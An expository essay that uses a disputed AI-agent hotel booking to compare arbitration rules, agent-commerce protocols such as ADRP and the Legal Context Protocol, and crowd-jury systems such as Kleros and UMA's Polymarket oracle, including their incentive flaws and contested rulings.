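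A provider might include a contract term making the agent's interpretation of any instruction final. In *Sutter*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts normally decide whether the parties agreed to arbitrate, unless there is "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties left this to the arbitrator. Justice Alito added that the other doctors had never asked this arbitrator to decide anything, and doubted that his ruling would bind them. By analogy, an agent should not settle the limits of its own authority unless its principal clearly agreed to that, and a sentence deep in the terms of service hardly shows clear agreement. Even if the term were prominent, the provider's own product would be deciding a claim against the provider.

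An adjudicator should therefore decide afresh what the mandate meant, and then consider whether any misreading by the agent was reasonable enough to excuse. Excusing reasonable misreadings already gives the provider some protection against being judged in hindsight.

If the firm and the provider submit their dispute to an arbitrator they have both chosen, a US court would defer to that arbitrator's reading of "no more than $200 a night", even though the agent's own reading deserves no such deference. The losing side would have almost no chance of overturning the arbitrator's reading.

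## How would an arbitration of such a claim run?

Arbitration is a private procedure in which an arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a judge. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding, and courts enforce it. The arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, which is usually a clause in terms they accepted before the dispute. They can also agree to arbitrate after a dispute begins, but by then one of them may benefit from delay.

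If the provider's terms require disputes with business customers to go to arbitration, the firm starts by sending a notice that describes the hotel booking, identifies the clause and asks for $42. The provider replies with its defence. The two sides may choose an arbitrator together. If they can't agree, an institution appoints one or sends them a list from which each side strikes names.

The arbitrator then sets a timetable for exchanging evidence. A hearing may follow, in person or by video, although written arguments are enough for many small cases. The arbitrator issues a written award, normally with reasons.

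If the provider doesn't pay, the firm can ask a court, including one abroad, to turn the award into a judgment. The guidance to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) notes that more than 165 countries have signed the New York Convention, so an award is generally easier to enforce overseas than a court judgment. The losing side can challenge an award only on narrow grounds. In the United States these are mainly fraud, bias, serious procedural unfairness and arbitrators exceeding their powers.

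### Questions an expert could settle

The parties can also use expert determination, in which they agree in advance to accept an expert's answer to a question. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it best for short factual issues, such as what an asset is worth or whether a specified event happened. The New York Convention does not cover these decisions, so they are harder to enforce abroad.

In the hotel case, an expert could measure the walking route, or check that the action log is intact and shows the agent opening the page with the $25 fee. An arbitrator is better suited to decide whether 2.1 km counts as "walking distance", because that depends on arguments about the firm's words and purpose. The parties can divide a dispute this way if their contract lists the issues that go to the expert.

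### Rules for small technical disputes

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that promotes English law for digital business, wrote its rules with smart contracts and cryptocurrency in mind. But parties can adopt them for any dispute by adding one sentence to a contract. The Society for Computers and Law, a British charity, appoints the arbitrators, who may be technologists or accountants as well as lawyers.

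JAMS (2024), a US company that administers arbitrations, has separate rules for disputes about AI. The rules' definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can complete tasks "that would otherwise require cognition". Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* points out that this could include a great many machines. A hotel-booking agent clearly qualifies, so the firm and the provider would have little to dispute on that point.

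| Step | UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | JAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the claim | 3 days | 14 days |
| Choice of arbitrator | The Society appoints one, taking account of the parties' preferences | Each side strikes two names from a list of at least five people with suitable technical experience |
| Evidence | The arbitrator decides what to receive | Up to 75 days after the first conference, or 105 days for experts |
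| Hearing | No right to one | Starts within 60 days of the 75-day cutoff, unless the parties waive it |
| Award | 30 days from appointment, if possible | 30 days from the end of the hearing |

A case under the UK rules should therefore take five or six weeks, while one at JAMS could take about five and a half months from the first conference. When the UK rules appeared, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys thought they might best suit simpler, lower-value technology disputes. The hotel claim fits that description, since an arbitrator could read all the relevant documents in an afternoon.

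Cost is a greater obstacle than time. Under both sets of rules the parties pay the arbitrator, and one hour of an arbitrator's work would cost far more than $42. Both sets also allow related cases to proceed together, so if 500 firms each claimed $42 from the same provider over compulsory hotel fees, the $21,000 total could justify a proper hearing. The arbitrator could decide once how the agent handled fees, but would still have to look at each firm's wording and travel policy.

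JAMS also offers final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose the more reasonable one. This could work well for valuing the hotel credit. A firm that called $642 in credit worthless, or a provider that called it as good as cash, would risk losing to a more moderate figure. Final-offer arbitration is less suitable for deciding what "refundable" means, because the arbitrator gives no reasons, so the provider would not learn how to change its agent.

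The UK rules have no special provisions on disclosing AI models. Under the JAMS rules, a party has to show its models, software or training data only to experts, in a secure environment that the party sets up. If both sides ask, the arbitrator appoints the experts, preferably from a list that JAMS keeps. The parties share the cost equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise.

This arrangement would let an expert rerun the hotel task on the original model without exposing the provider's trade secrets. But the rules also forbid experts to take "any produced materials or information" out of the secure environment. If applied literally, this could stop an expert from reporting that the agent joined the loyalty scheme in 14 of 20 runs. The parties should agree at the start that experts may take test results out. The firm should also specifically request the log's timestamps, since JAMS does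 not normally require parties to produce metadata.

### Which terms did the agents accept?

An arbitrator needs to know which terms the parties agreed to, which may be hard to establish when two agents made the contract. Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, discuss this problem in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026) and argue that the market probably won't supply the missing legal infrastructure by itself. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman expect courts and regulators to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They would prefer the companies building agent commerce to work out the infrastructure deliberately.

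In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack retells the paper's main example. Because of a configuration error, a manufacturer's purchasing agent accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover its suppliers' legal liabilities. The agent completes 12,000 transactions on those terms over one weekend. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says the company has ratified most of the deals by the time anyone notices the clause.

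The example shows how quickly one error can spread, but its conclusion about ratification is debatable. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, people are generally not bound by a ratification if they didn't know the material facts and didn't realise that they didn't know them. The manufacturer could argue that nobody had seen the clause. Its suppliers could reply that a company that lets software accept thousands of contracts unread has knowingly taken that risk. Consumer Finance Monitor, reporting on a later discussion with McCormack and Hoffman, adds that errors repeated across so many transactions could lead to class actions.

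The American Arbitration Association's practical proposal is the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that it launched on June 24, 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. Under the protocol, described in the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a seller publishes its terms where agents can find them, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact document. The buyer's agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks that they match the fingerprint. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy to prove which version applied.

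A preview of the Legal Context Protocol shows optional fields for the dispute resolution method, the jurisdiction and a standard arbitration clause. McCormack says sellers will not have to include the clause, which weakens any suspicion that the association designed the protocol to bring in arbitration work.

In the hotel case, the protocol could prove that the hotel's terms offered only credit when the agent booked. That would help the hotel against the firm, but it would not show what the firm had told its agent or whether the agent had authority to accept those terms. McCormack says that the protocol does not address mistakes by models or agents that hallucinate authority. The association also accepts that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable.

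Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) counted more than twenty protocols for agent commerce in March 2026 and found that none dealt with transactions that go wrong. However, at least one published proposal, Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), had already set out a way for AI agents to file and resolve disputes themselves. That draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard.

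### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*; Stone, 2026) proposes a complete procedure for disputes over purchases that agents make from one another. Ben Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, published it in April as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. He replaced it on 4 September with a revision that expires on 8 March 2027.

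Stone first distinguishes proving what an agent did from proving that it complied. He says, without citing a study, that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service, are about unclear specifications rather than whether someone acted.

Before an agent starts work, its principal signs an "Arbitration Mandate" that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and the size of the appeal panel. Unless both principals have signed one, their agents can make only the simplest class of purchase. A principal can replace the mandate later, but not for transactions already under way. In April, Stone wrote that this document made the protocol enforceable without any change in the law, but the September version forbids companies from presenting the protocol as a guarantee that a court will order arbitration.

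Only principals can file a dispute. An agent may send its principal a short warning that something looks wrong, but the warning lapses if the principal doesn't act in time. This is a sensible difference from Kotecha's proposal, because the legal claim belongs to the firm and an agent should not control complaints about its own work. But the warnings have limited value, because an agent that believed the $200 cap covered only the room rate would see nothing to report.

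Stone then divides disputes into two classes. Code settles "cryptographic" disputes, such as those over a broken hash chain or an expired credential, and arbitrators settle "semantic" ones, such as those over whether the result was fit for its purpose. The arbitrators apply acceptance criteria that the parties wrote into the purchase record in advance. If the record has no criteria, the dispute still goes to arbitration.

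A random process picks the arbitrators, so neither side can choose them, and anyone can check the selection. They sign a ruling that releases the money to the seller, returns it to the buyer or splits it. The ruling is added to the record without erasing any earlier entry. Either side can appeal once to a larger panel, whose decision is final within the protocol.

Later arbitrators must look for earlier rulings on similar purchases and either follow them or explain why the new case differs. The index relies on a fingerprint of the purchase template, and even a small change in wording changes the fingerprint. Stone leaves searching for similar templates to a later version, and until then arbitrators could easily miss a relevant ruling. The ruling also contains only a fingerprint of the arbitrators' reasons, so somebody else has to keep the text.

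### The $642 booking under ADRP

The hotel dispute falls within Stone's middle tier, which handles transactions up to $1,000. The numbers below are the same in both versions.

| Item | Rule | Hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of the transaction | $64.20 |
| Arbitrators | AI panel from a list SwarmSync curates | AI panel |
| Target for a ruling | 4 hours | 4 hours |
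| Arbitrators' pay | 2% of the transaction, from the loser | $12.84 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Appeal fee | 1.5 times the filing fee | $96.30 |

The filing fee is $64.20, more than the $42 in dispute, because Stone calculates it from the whole transaction. A filer gets the fee back after winning, but a losing filer forfeits half of it if they raised new evidence, or all of it if the claim was frivolous. Leaving aside the arbitrators' pay, a firm that would forfeit half the fee should file only if its chance of winning is above 32.10/(42 + 32.10), or about 43%. If it would forfeit the whole fee, the threshold rises to 64.20/(42 + 64.20), or about 60%.

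The firm might gain little even if it won. In Stone's worked example, a small business asks for a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The panel returns $175 to the business but keeps half of the $25 filing fee because the business did not fully succeed. If a panel treated a $42 partial refund the same way, the firm would lose $32.10 of its fee and come out only $9.90 ahead.

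The 72 hours could also run out before the firm knows it has a complaint. If the period starts when the agent delivers the booking confirmation, and the hotel collects the $25 fee at the front desk weeks later, the money would already have gone to the seller, because silence releases it by default. The 12-hour appeal period is also short, since a ruling at 6 p.m. on a Friday would become final at 6 a.m. on Saturday.

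Stone's September draft contradicts itself on what happens if the panel misses its four-hour target. The April version required a refund to the buyer, so the firm would have recovered $642 over a $42 complaint because the arbitrators were slow. The September text instead recommends holding the money and assigning a new panel, which is much fairer to the hotel, but the table of time limits still contains the old refund rule.

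### Can code decide whether the agent exceeded its mandate?

The firm's complaint about the $200 cap falls under "mandate_scope", one of Stone's dispute types, which covers an agent that acted outside the limits of the purchase. In the April version, one table lists this type among the disputes that code settles. Another table, which matches ADRP's categories to those of a related protocol, lists it among the disputes that need judgment. The draft forbids sending disputes that code settles to arbitration, so the complaint could go to a panel under the second table but not under the first.

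The September version drops the second table, so "mandate_scope" now belongs only to the class that code settles. This removes the contradiction but gives the less convincing answer. If the purchase record tests only the room rate, the code will reject the firm's complaint, and no arbitrator will consider what the cap meant.

The firm could try to avoid this by filing under "spec_ambiguity", which goes to arbitrators. Much would then depend on the label a claimant chose. Stone requires the software to check that the label matches the evidence and to reclassify or reject the claim if it doesn't. For the hotel booking, the software would have to decide whether the cap was clear, which is most of the dispute.

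The part that is supposed to run automatically also has a gap. Stone's only algorithm for resolving a dispute checks the signatures, the order of events and the arbitrator's credentials, then carries out the arbitrator's verdict. It never compares a purchase with its limits and can't run without a signed ruling, so as written it can't settle a "mandate_scope" dispute without the arbitrator whom the draft excludes.

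A better rule would let code reject purchases that break a limit both sides accept as exact, such as a date or a total price including fees. Any dispute over what the limit meant would go to an arbitrator, even if the purchase had passed every check.

### The provider is missing

Under ADRP, the parties are always the two principals in a transaction, here the firm and the hotel. The provider that built the booking agent is not a party. The money in dispute is the payment held for the hotel, so if the panel awarded the firm $42, the hotel would lose that amount, even though it may never have seen the limit the agent allegedly broke.

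Stone's Portland example has the same weakness. The panel finds that the agent's choice of city was reasonable, yet takes 70% of the price from a hotel that did nothing wrong. Under *Ireland v Livingston*, the business would have had to accept the agent's reading and pay the hotel the full $250. At best, it could have claimed against its provider because the agent did not ask which Portland the business meant.

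The protocol could be adapted by having the provider sign an advance agreement with the firm and set aside money for claims. The filing fee could be 10% of the amount in dispute, or $4.20 here. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract that could also be used, in which buyer and seller must both sign a statement of who owes what if the work falls short. A provider that sold bookings as a service could sign as the seller. Sharma's draft leaves the choice of a dispute forum to others.

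ADRP is also one company's proposal, and that company would choose the first arbitrators. The Internet Engineering Task Force's status page lists Stone's draft as an individual submission with no recorded consensus. ADRP covers only disputes between US businesses. Stone credits its design to a brainstorming session by a panel of nine software agents, and in April he named one of them, Quantifier, as the source of the fees and time limits. He calls for a 90-day pilot before general release but reports no results from one, so nobody has yet shown that the four-hour target for a ruling is realistic.

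### People who never signed

Any arbitration of an agent's actions can be challenged over consent. If the firm itself accepted the provider's terms, including the arbitration clause, consent raises no special difficulty in its claim against the provider. Consent is harder to establish for a clause in the hotel's terms, because the agent accepted it, possibly without anyone at the firm reading it. Patel asks how the principal accepted such terms and how much of the transaction was left to the agent's discretion.

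According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an agent can probably commit its user to a contract even if no human reviews it, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. But even if a room reservation made by an agent is binding, the arbitration clause that comes with it may not be. Authority over one task may not include authority to give up a trial, as in the case of the lawyer who signed a hospital's arbitration form for a client.

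The argument can become circular. The firm says its agent had no authority to accept the arbitration clause, and the hotel wants an arbitrator to decide that, but the arbitrator's own power depends on the clause. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sutter*, a court normally decides that question. The JAMS rules give it to the arbitrator, but they can't bind a firm that never agreed to use them. The best available answer is for the firm to sign in advance, as in Stone's draft. This works only if a person with authority signs after seeing a clear explanation, and only for disputes with companies that have also signed.

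The developer of the underlying model may not have signed anything with the firm, even if its model caused the error. US courts sometimes hold a company to an arbitration clause it didn't sign, for example when it claims benefits under the same contract, but they have little reason to do so when a developer stays out of the dispute. The provider could solve this by requiring its suppliers to join any arbitration about its agent. Otherwise the firm can still claim against the provider, which would have to recover its loss from the developer separately.

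### Clauses that users can't refuse

A user may knowingly accept an arbitration clause without having had a real choice, because the provider rarely negotiates its standard terms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce warns that a consumer with a claim under £5,000 against a business may be entitled to go to court despite having agreed to the Taskforce's rules. US courts protect consumers less and generally enforce arbitration clauses against them, including clauses that ban class actions. A small firm booking a hotel is not a consumer, so it would usually get less protection than a consumer would.

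Providers can reply that few people would sue over $42 in any court, so quick, cheap arbitration may give users a remedy they would otherwise never seek. That is persuasive if the procedure is cheap. A $64.20 fee is too high for a $42 claim, and so is a share of a private arbitrator's bill. A provider that wants users to accept its arbitration clause should pay everything above a small filing charge, let users choose a small-claims court instead, and have no more influence than the user over the choice of arbitrator.

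### Secrecy and lost precedent

Arbitration is usually confidential. According to JAMS's *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age*, its AI rules require the parties and their lawyers to keep the proceedings and the award secret, while its general rules bind only JAMS and the arbitrator. The AI rules allow disclosures required by law, so the firm could answer an FTC demand but could not warn other customers about what it had learned.

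Confidentiality protects the firm's travel records and the provider's standing instructions, and it may make a provider more willing to hand over a full reasoning trace. But it favours the side that appears in many cases. A provider that has arbitrated fifty disputes about hotel fees knows how arbitrators tend to read "$200 a night", while the next customer has no past rulings to consult.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce allows an arbitrator to publish an anonymised award of general interest, but only if neither party objects. A provider that has lost has a reason to object. For agent disputes, it would be better to publish a short anonymised ruling by default. The ruling would include the instruction, the disputed action and the arbitrator's interpretation of the instruction, and a party could remove only details that would identify it or reveal a trade secret. Such rulings would not bind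 later arbitrators, but a provider that kept losing disputes over compulsory fees could no longer tell new customers that the question had never come up.

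## What happened when online juries decided smart-contract disputes?

Hiring an arbitrator over $42 makes little sense, so since 2018 developers of blockchain systems have tried the cheaper option of paying strangers on the internet to read the evidence and vote. A smart contract can't judge whether a website or video is good enough to pay for, and the fight over The DAO had shown that many users would not accept whatever the code did.

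These votes form a large public record of strangers deciding whether events matched a few lines of text. An adjudicator in the hotel case has much the same task.

### How Kleros decides a case

Kleros runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Lesaege, George and Ast (2020), in *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0*, explain it with the story of Alice, an entrepreneur in France, who hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website and is unhappy with his work. Their smart contract holds Bob's pay and names Kleros as arbitrator. A case then runs as follows:

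1. The contract specifies one of Kleros's specialised courts, the number of jurors and the rulings they can choose from, such as "Reimburse Alice" or "Pay Bob".
2. People who want to serve in that court stake a token called PNK, which means that they deposit it and can lose some of it. They don't have to prove who they are or what they know.
3. When a dispute begins, Alice and Bob submit evidence and the software draws jurors at random. Staking more tokens raises a person's chance of selection, and one person can occasionally fill two seats.
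4. Each juror reads the evidence and the court's written policy, then votes. In most courts the software at first records only a cryptographic fingerprint of each vote, so jurors can't copy one another.
5. The jurors reveal their votes, and the contract carries out the ruling with the most support. Jurors who chose it share the arbitration fees and the tokens that the other jurors lose.
6. A party who dislikes the result can pay for an appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one.

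The jury grows from three jurors to seven, then 15, then 31, so bribing a majority gets more expensive at each stage. The last jury's ruling also determines which jurors get paid for the earlier rounds.

### Why a juror may vote against her own reading

Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with each other because it has no other way to tell whether they did their job. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that jurors on a fixed fee could vote at random without opening the evidence. Kleros's designers hope that the correct answer will be a Schelling point, an answer people pick because it stands out when they have to match each other's choices without communicating.

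The game theorist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea with two strangers who have to meet in New York but can't arrange where or when. Lesaege and colleagues say the most common answer is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In their essay *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026), Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmueller say many people choose Times Square, so what stands out evidently depends on who is answering.

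Suppose three Kleros jurors have to decide whether the $25 hotel fee counts toward the $200 cap. The fees come to $5 per juror, and each juror can lose a $10 deposit. One of them reads the instruction carefully and concludes that the fee counts. If nobody appeals, her payoff depends on the other two:

| The other two jurors | She votes "fee counts" | She votes "room rate only" |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote "fee counts" | +$5 | −$10 |
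| They split | +$12.50 | +$12.50 |
| Both vote "room rate only" | −$10 | +$5 |

If the others split, her vote decides the case, and she shares $15 in fees and one lost deposit with the juror on her side. Suppose she thinks that each of the others has an independent 80% chance of choosing the room rate, perhaps because hotels usually advertise it. Voting for her own reading then has an expected value of

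0.04 × $5 + 0.32 × $12.50 − 0.64 × $10 = −$2.20

while voting for the room rate is worth $6.80. She makes $9 more by voting against her own reading, and whether that reading is correct doesn't enter the calculation.

The same payments favour honesty if she expects the others to read as carefully as she does, because her own conclusion is then her best guide to theirs. The size of the deposit also matters. In this example, a juror who tosses a coin makes an average of $2.30, but she would lose an average of 40 cents if the deposit were $25.

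Appeals can also reward an honest dissenter. If she alone votes that the fee counts and a later jury agrees, she collects all three jurors' fees and the other two jurors' deposits, or $35. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. But at $5 a juror, an appeal to a jury of seven costs $35 and one to a jury of 15 costs $75, so a party with $42 at stake would rarely appeal more than once.

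Outsiders can exploit the payments too. In a "p + epsilon" attack, a briber promises to reward jurors who vote for a wrong answer, but only if that answer loses. If the promised reward is large enough, each juror earns more by voting for the wrong answer, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the wrong answer wins and the briber pays nothing. *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review partly written by Kleros staff, argues that the attack needs a much larger budget when majority voters share the deposits lost by the minority, as at Kleros, than when each majority voter gets a fixed reward. The review acknowledges that this still needs testing over longer periods and with different groups of jurors.

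### The record of Kleros and Aragon Court

Kleros had completed more than 1,500 disputes by October 2023, according to *Decentralized justice*. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that they were about curated lists, payments held in escrow, insurance and token listings, with a few about social networks and grants. Disputes over curated lists are especially similar to complaints about a mandate, because jurors compare a submission with written criteria. Kleros juries also decide some customer complaints for Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. Lemon's customers complain about things like failed transfers and unauthorised withdrawals.

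The number of cases doesn't show how many jurors failed to vote, how often they disagreed or how often the loser appealed, but researchers could count all three from the blockchain. A high rate of agreement would prove little about accuracy, because Kleros pays jurors to agree with each other. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, and called the claim that jurors converge on the truth conjecture. To test that claim, independent experts would have to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the jurors' votes.

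Aragon Court worked almost the same way and served organisations that ran on Aragon's software. It had settled fewer than 50 disputes by March 2023, and by October *Decentralized justice* listed Aragon among the projects nobody was actively maintaining. With so few cases, jurors had little reason to keep tokens on deposit.

No published study or dataset appears to support the claim in Stone's ADRP draft that about 40% of Kleros cases depend on unclear specifications. He attributes the figure to "empirical data from Kleros", but the only Kleros source he cites is its home page. The figure might be roughly right, but it doesn't give designers reliable evidence of how often agent disputes will need interpretation.

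### UMA's optimistic oracle

Far more money depends on votes at UMA (Universal Market Access), which settles questions for Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if they are right. UMA runs an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts to a blockchain. It calls the oracle "optimistic" because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects.

Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. A challenger must post an equal bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge can restart the process with a new proposal, while a later one can send the question to a vote of people who have staked UMA's token. They vote in secret over two to four days,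 and those who vote for a losing answer forfeit some tokens.

At Kleros, tokens affect a person's chance of getting a seat, but each seat has one vote. UMA has no jury, so every staked token counts and the largest holders can vote on every dispute. Its voters also make the final decision, since nobody can appeal to a larger panel.

Most proposed answers go unchallenged. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, about 1%. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 votes in UMA's records. In 54% of them, the voters decided that it was too early to answer, which was usually a simple question. Public criticism has focused on a few disputes that were much harder or involved much more money.

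### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet* reports that the rules required official confirmation from both governments. The governments had reached no agreement when a user proposed "Yes" as the answer. Another user challenged it, but UMA's voters upheld it. The price of "Yes" implied a 9% chance on 24 March and 100% the next day, according to cryptonewz (2025). The two governments did not sign a minerals deal until 30 April.

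Reports differ on who caused the result. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a rival jury system, attributes it to one actor with about 25% of the voting power, and Coinlive mentions five million votes that one holder reportedly cast through several accounts. Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names an account with about 1.3 million tokens and adds that nobody seems to have made a large profit.

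UMA's threshold for settling a market is 65%, so a quarter of the votes was not enough, and other holders must have voted "Yes" as well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, plausibly suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders backing a wrong answer. Some may also have misread the news. The voters gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they were bribed, made a mistake or feared losing tokens.

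Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). If the rules were as Coinlive describes them, the result was clearly wrong, because "official confirmation" cannot cover a deal that neither government had agreed to.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

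Polymarket's question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" was much less clear. According to the copy of the rules in an essf.pages.dev document arguing for "Yes", the market required a photograph or video of the Ukrainian president wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source and did not define "suit".

In late June, Volodymyr Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. Others objected that it lacked a tie and was not a matching set. UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit he wore in Rome was not a suit.

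The question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares of staked tokens:

| Dispute | "Yes" | "Not yet" | "No" | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | – | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% | – |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

Polymarket settled the market as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million. This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion.

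The lopsided votes don't show that "No" was the better answer. The May ruling gave voters an obvious answer to coordinate on, so even someone who thought the jacket was part of a suit had a financial reason to vote "No". Following that ruling also had some merit, since traders could have read it before they bet. But the rules referred to credible reporting, so voters should have considered what reputable outlets called the outfit, whatever they thought of it themselves. On that basis, there was a respectable case for "Yes". The votes came without reasons, so nobody can check whether voters applied that test.

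### Larger disputes in 2026

Polymarket later ran a market on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale on 1 June. According to Coinspeaker, Polymarket argued that the sale did not count because nobody had confirmed it before the deadline. UMA's voters agreed, with 98.6% of the voting power behind "No", according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026). Coinspeaker puts the amount in the market at $80 million, while Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* puts it at $150 million.

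The disagreement was about whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the proof. On an ordinary reading, a company sells by 31 May if the sale happens by then, and a filing on 1 June is evidence of it. Polymarket's reading holds only if the rules also required confirmation by the deadline. Two traders sued in New York on 3 July. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, they claim in their complaint that the rules designated the 1 June filing as the source. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that the whole process is open to manipulation.

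An even larger market, worth $345 million, stalled in June over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). An adjudicator can easily decide that an agreement expressly limited to 60 days isn't permanent, but the decision is harder if the agreement has no end date and commits both sides to further talks.

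The people who write the questions can also issue clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them, most issued after the system had opened a request for an answer but before anyone proposed one. By then, traders may have bought shares based on the old wording. A provider with the same power could announce, after the firm complained, that "$200 a night" had always meant the room rate. Clarifications are useful for later bookings, but an adjudicator should read each instruction as it stood when the agent acted.

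UMA has also introduced a version of its oracle that lets a platform restrict who may propose answers. This should reduce premature proposals, which cause more than half of the disputes that reach a vote. The restriction does not apply to voters, so it would not have changed the Strategy vote.

### Who controls the votes

*SoK* reports that in 2025 the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. The Defiant gives a lower figure, about 30% of average turnout for the ten largest voters, so the estimate evidently depends on the measure and the date. Both figures may understate how concentrated control is, because one person can own several wallets.

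Concentration is most dangerous when voters can bet on the result. Suppose a group of traders would gain $10 million from a wrong ruling, and all voters have staked tokens worth a total of $12 million. With a 65% threshold, the group needs $7.8 million of those tokens, so it would still profit if it lost them all. Voters would have to stake at least $10 million / 0.65, or about $15.4 million, to make the attack unprofitable.

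Liu and colleagues applied a test of this kind to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and found 24 in which the total stake was too small. That count understates the problem, because UMA treats the majority's answer as correct and so doesn't penalise a majority that lies. The attackers' only certain loss would be any fall in the token's price.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer who could penalise voters after a wrong result, and paying voters enough to check the evidence. In their simulation, rewards of less than $500 per market were enough for 99% of the markets that passed the stake test, even when checking cost each voter $4 on average. But they exclude ambiguous questions, where a reviewer has no correct answer to judge the voters against. Their design would therefore help with the Ukraine market but probably not with the suit market, which the dispute over "$200 a night"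 more closely resembles.

### How often did the votes follow the rules?

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often UMA's voters followed a market's written rules or the rules' evident purpose. The closest study is *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), which gave five AI models 259 disputed markets and asked them to apply the rules using only information from before the vote. The best model matched UMA's result in 232 markets (89.58%) and the worst in 185 (71.43%).

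This agreement is mildly reassuring, because a process that ignored the rules would be unlikely to match so well. But either UMA or the best model could have been wrong in the 27 markets where they disagreed, and both could have made the same mistake in markets where they agreed. The models may also have seen some of the results in training. To find the true error rate, someone would have to read the rules and evidence for each market.

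Evidence conflicts on whether bad wording causes disputes. Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether users would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from events and unclear evidence. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* reports better predictions. Free Systems had a model grade rules for ten kinds of flaw, then trained a second program on the grades. Given a disputed contract and an undisputed one, the program picked the disputed one about three times in four.

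Part of the difference may be that Free Systems left out disputes over premature answers, which have little to do with wording. Free Systems also acknowledges that its grader may have remembered some famous disputes. The flaws that best predicted trouble were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and no named source. The hotel instruction has the first flaw because it doesn't define "walking distance" or "refundable". Naming a source isn't always enough, since the Strategy traders had one and still disagreed about the deadline.

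### Is a majority vote an award?

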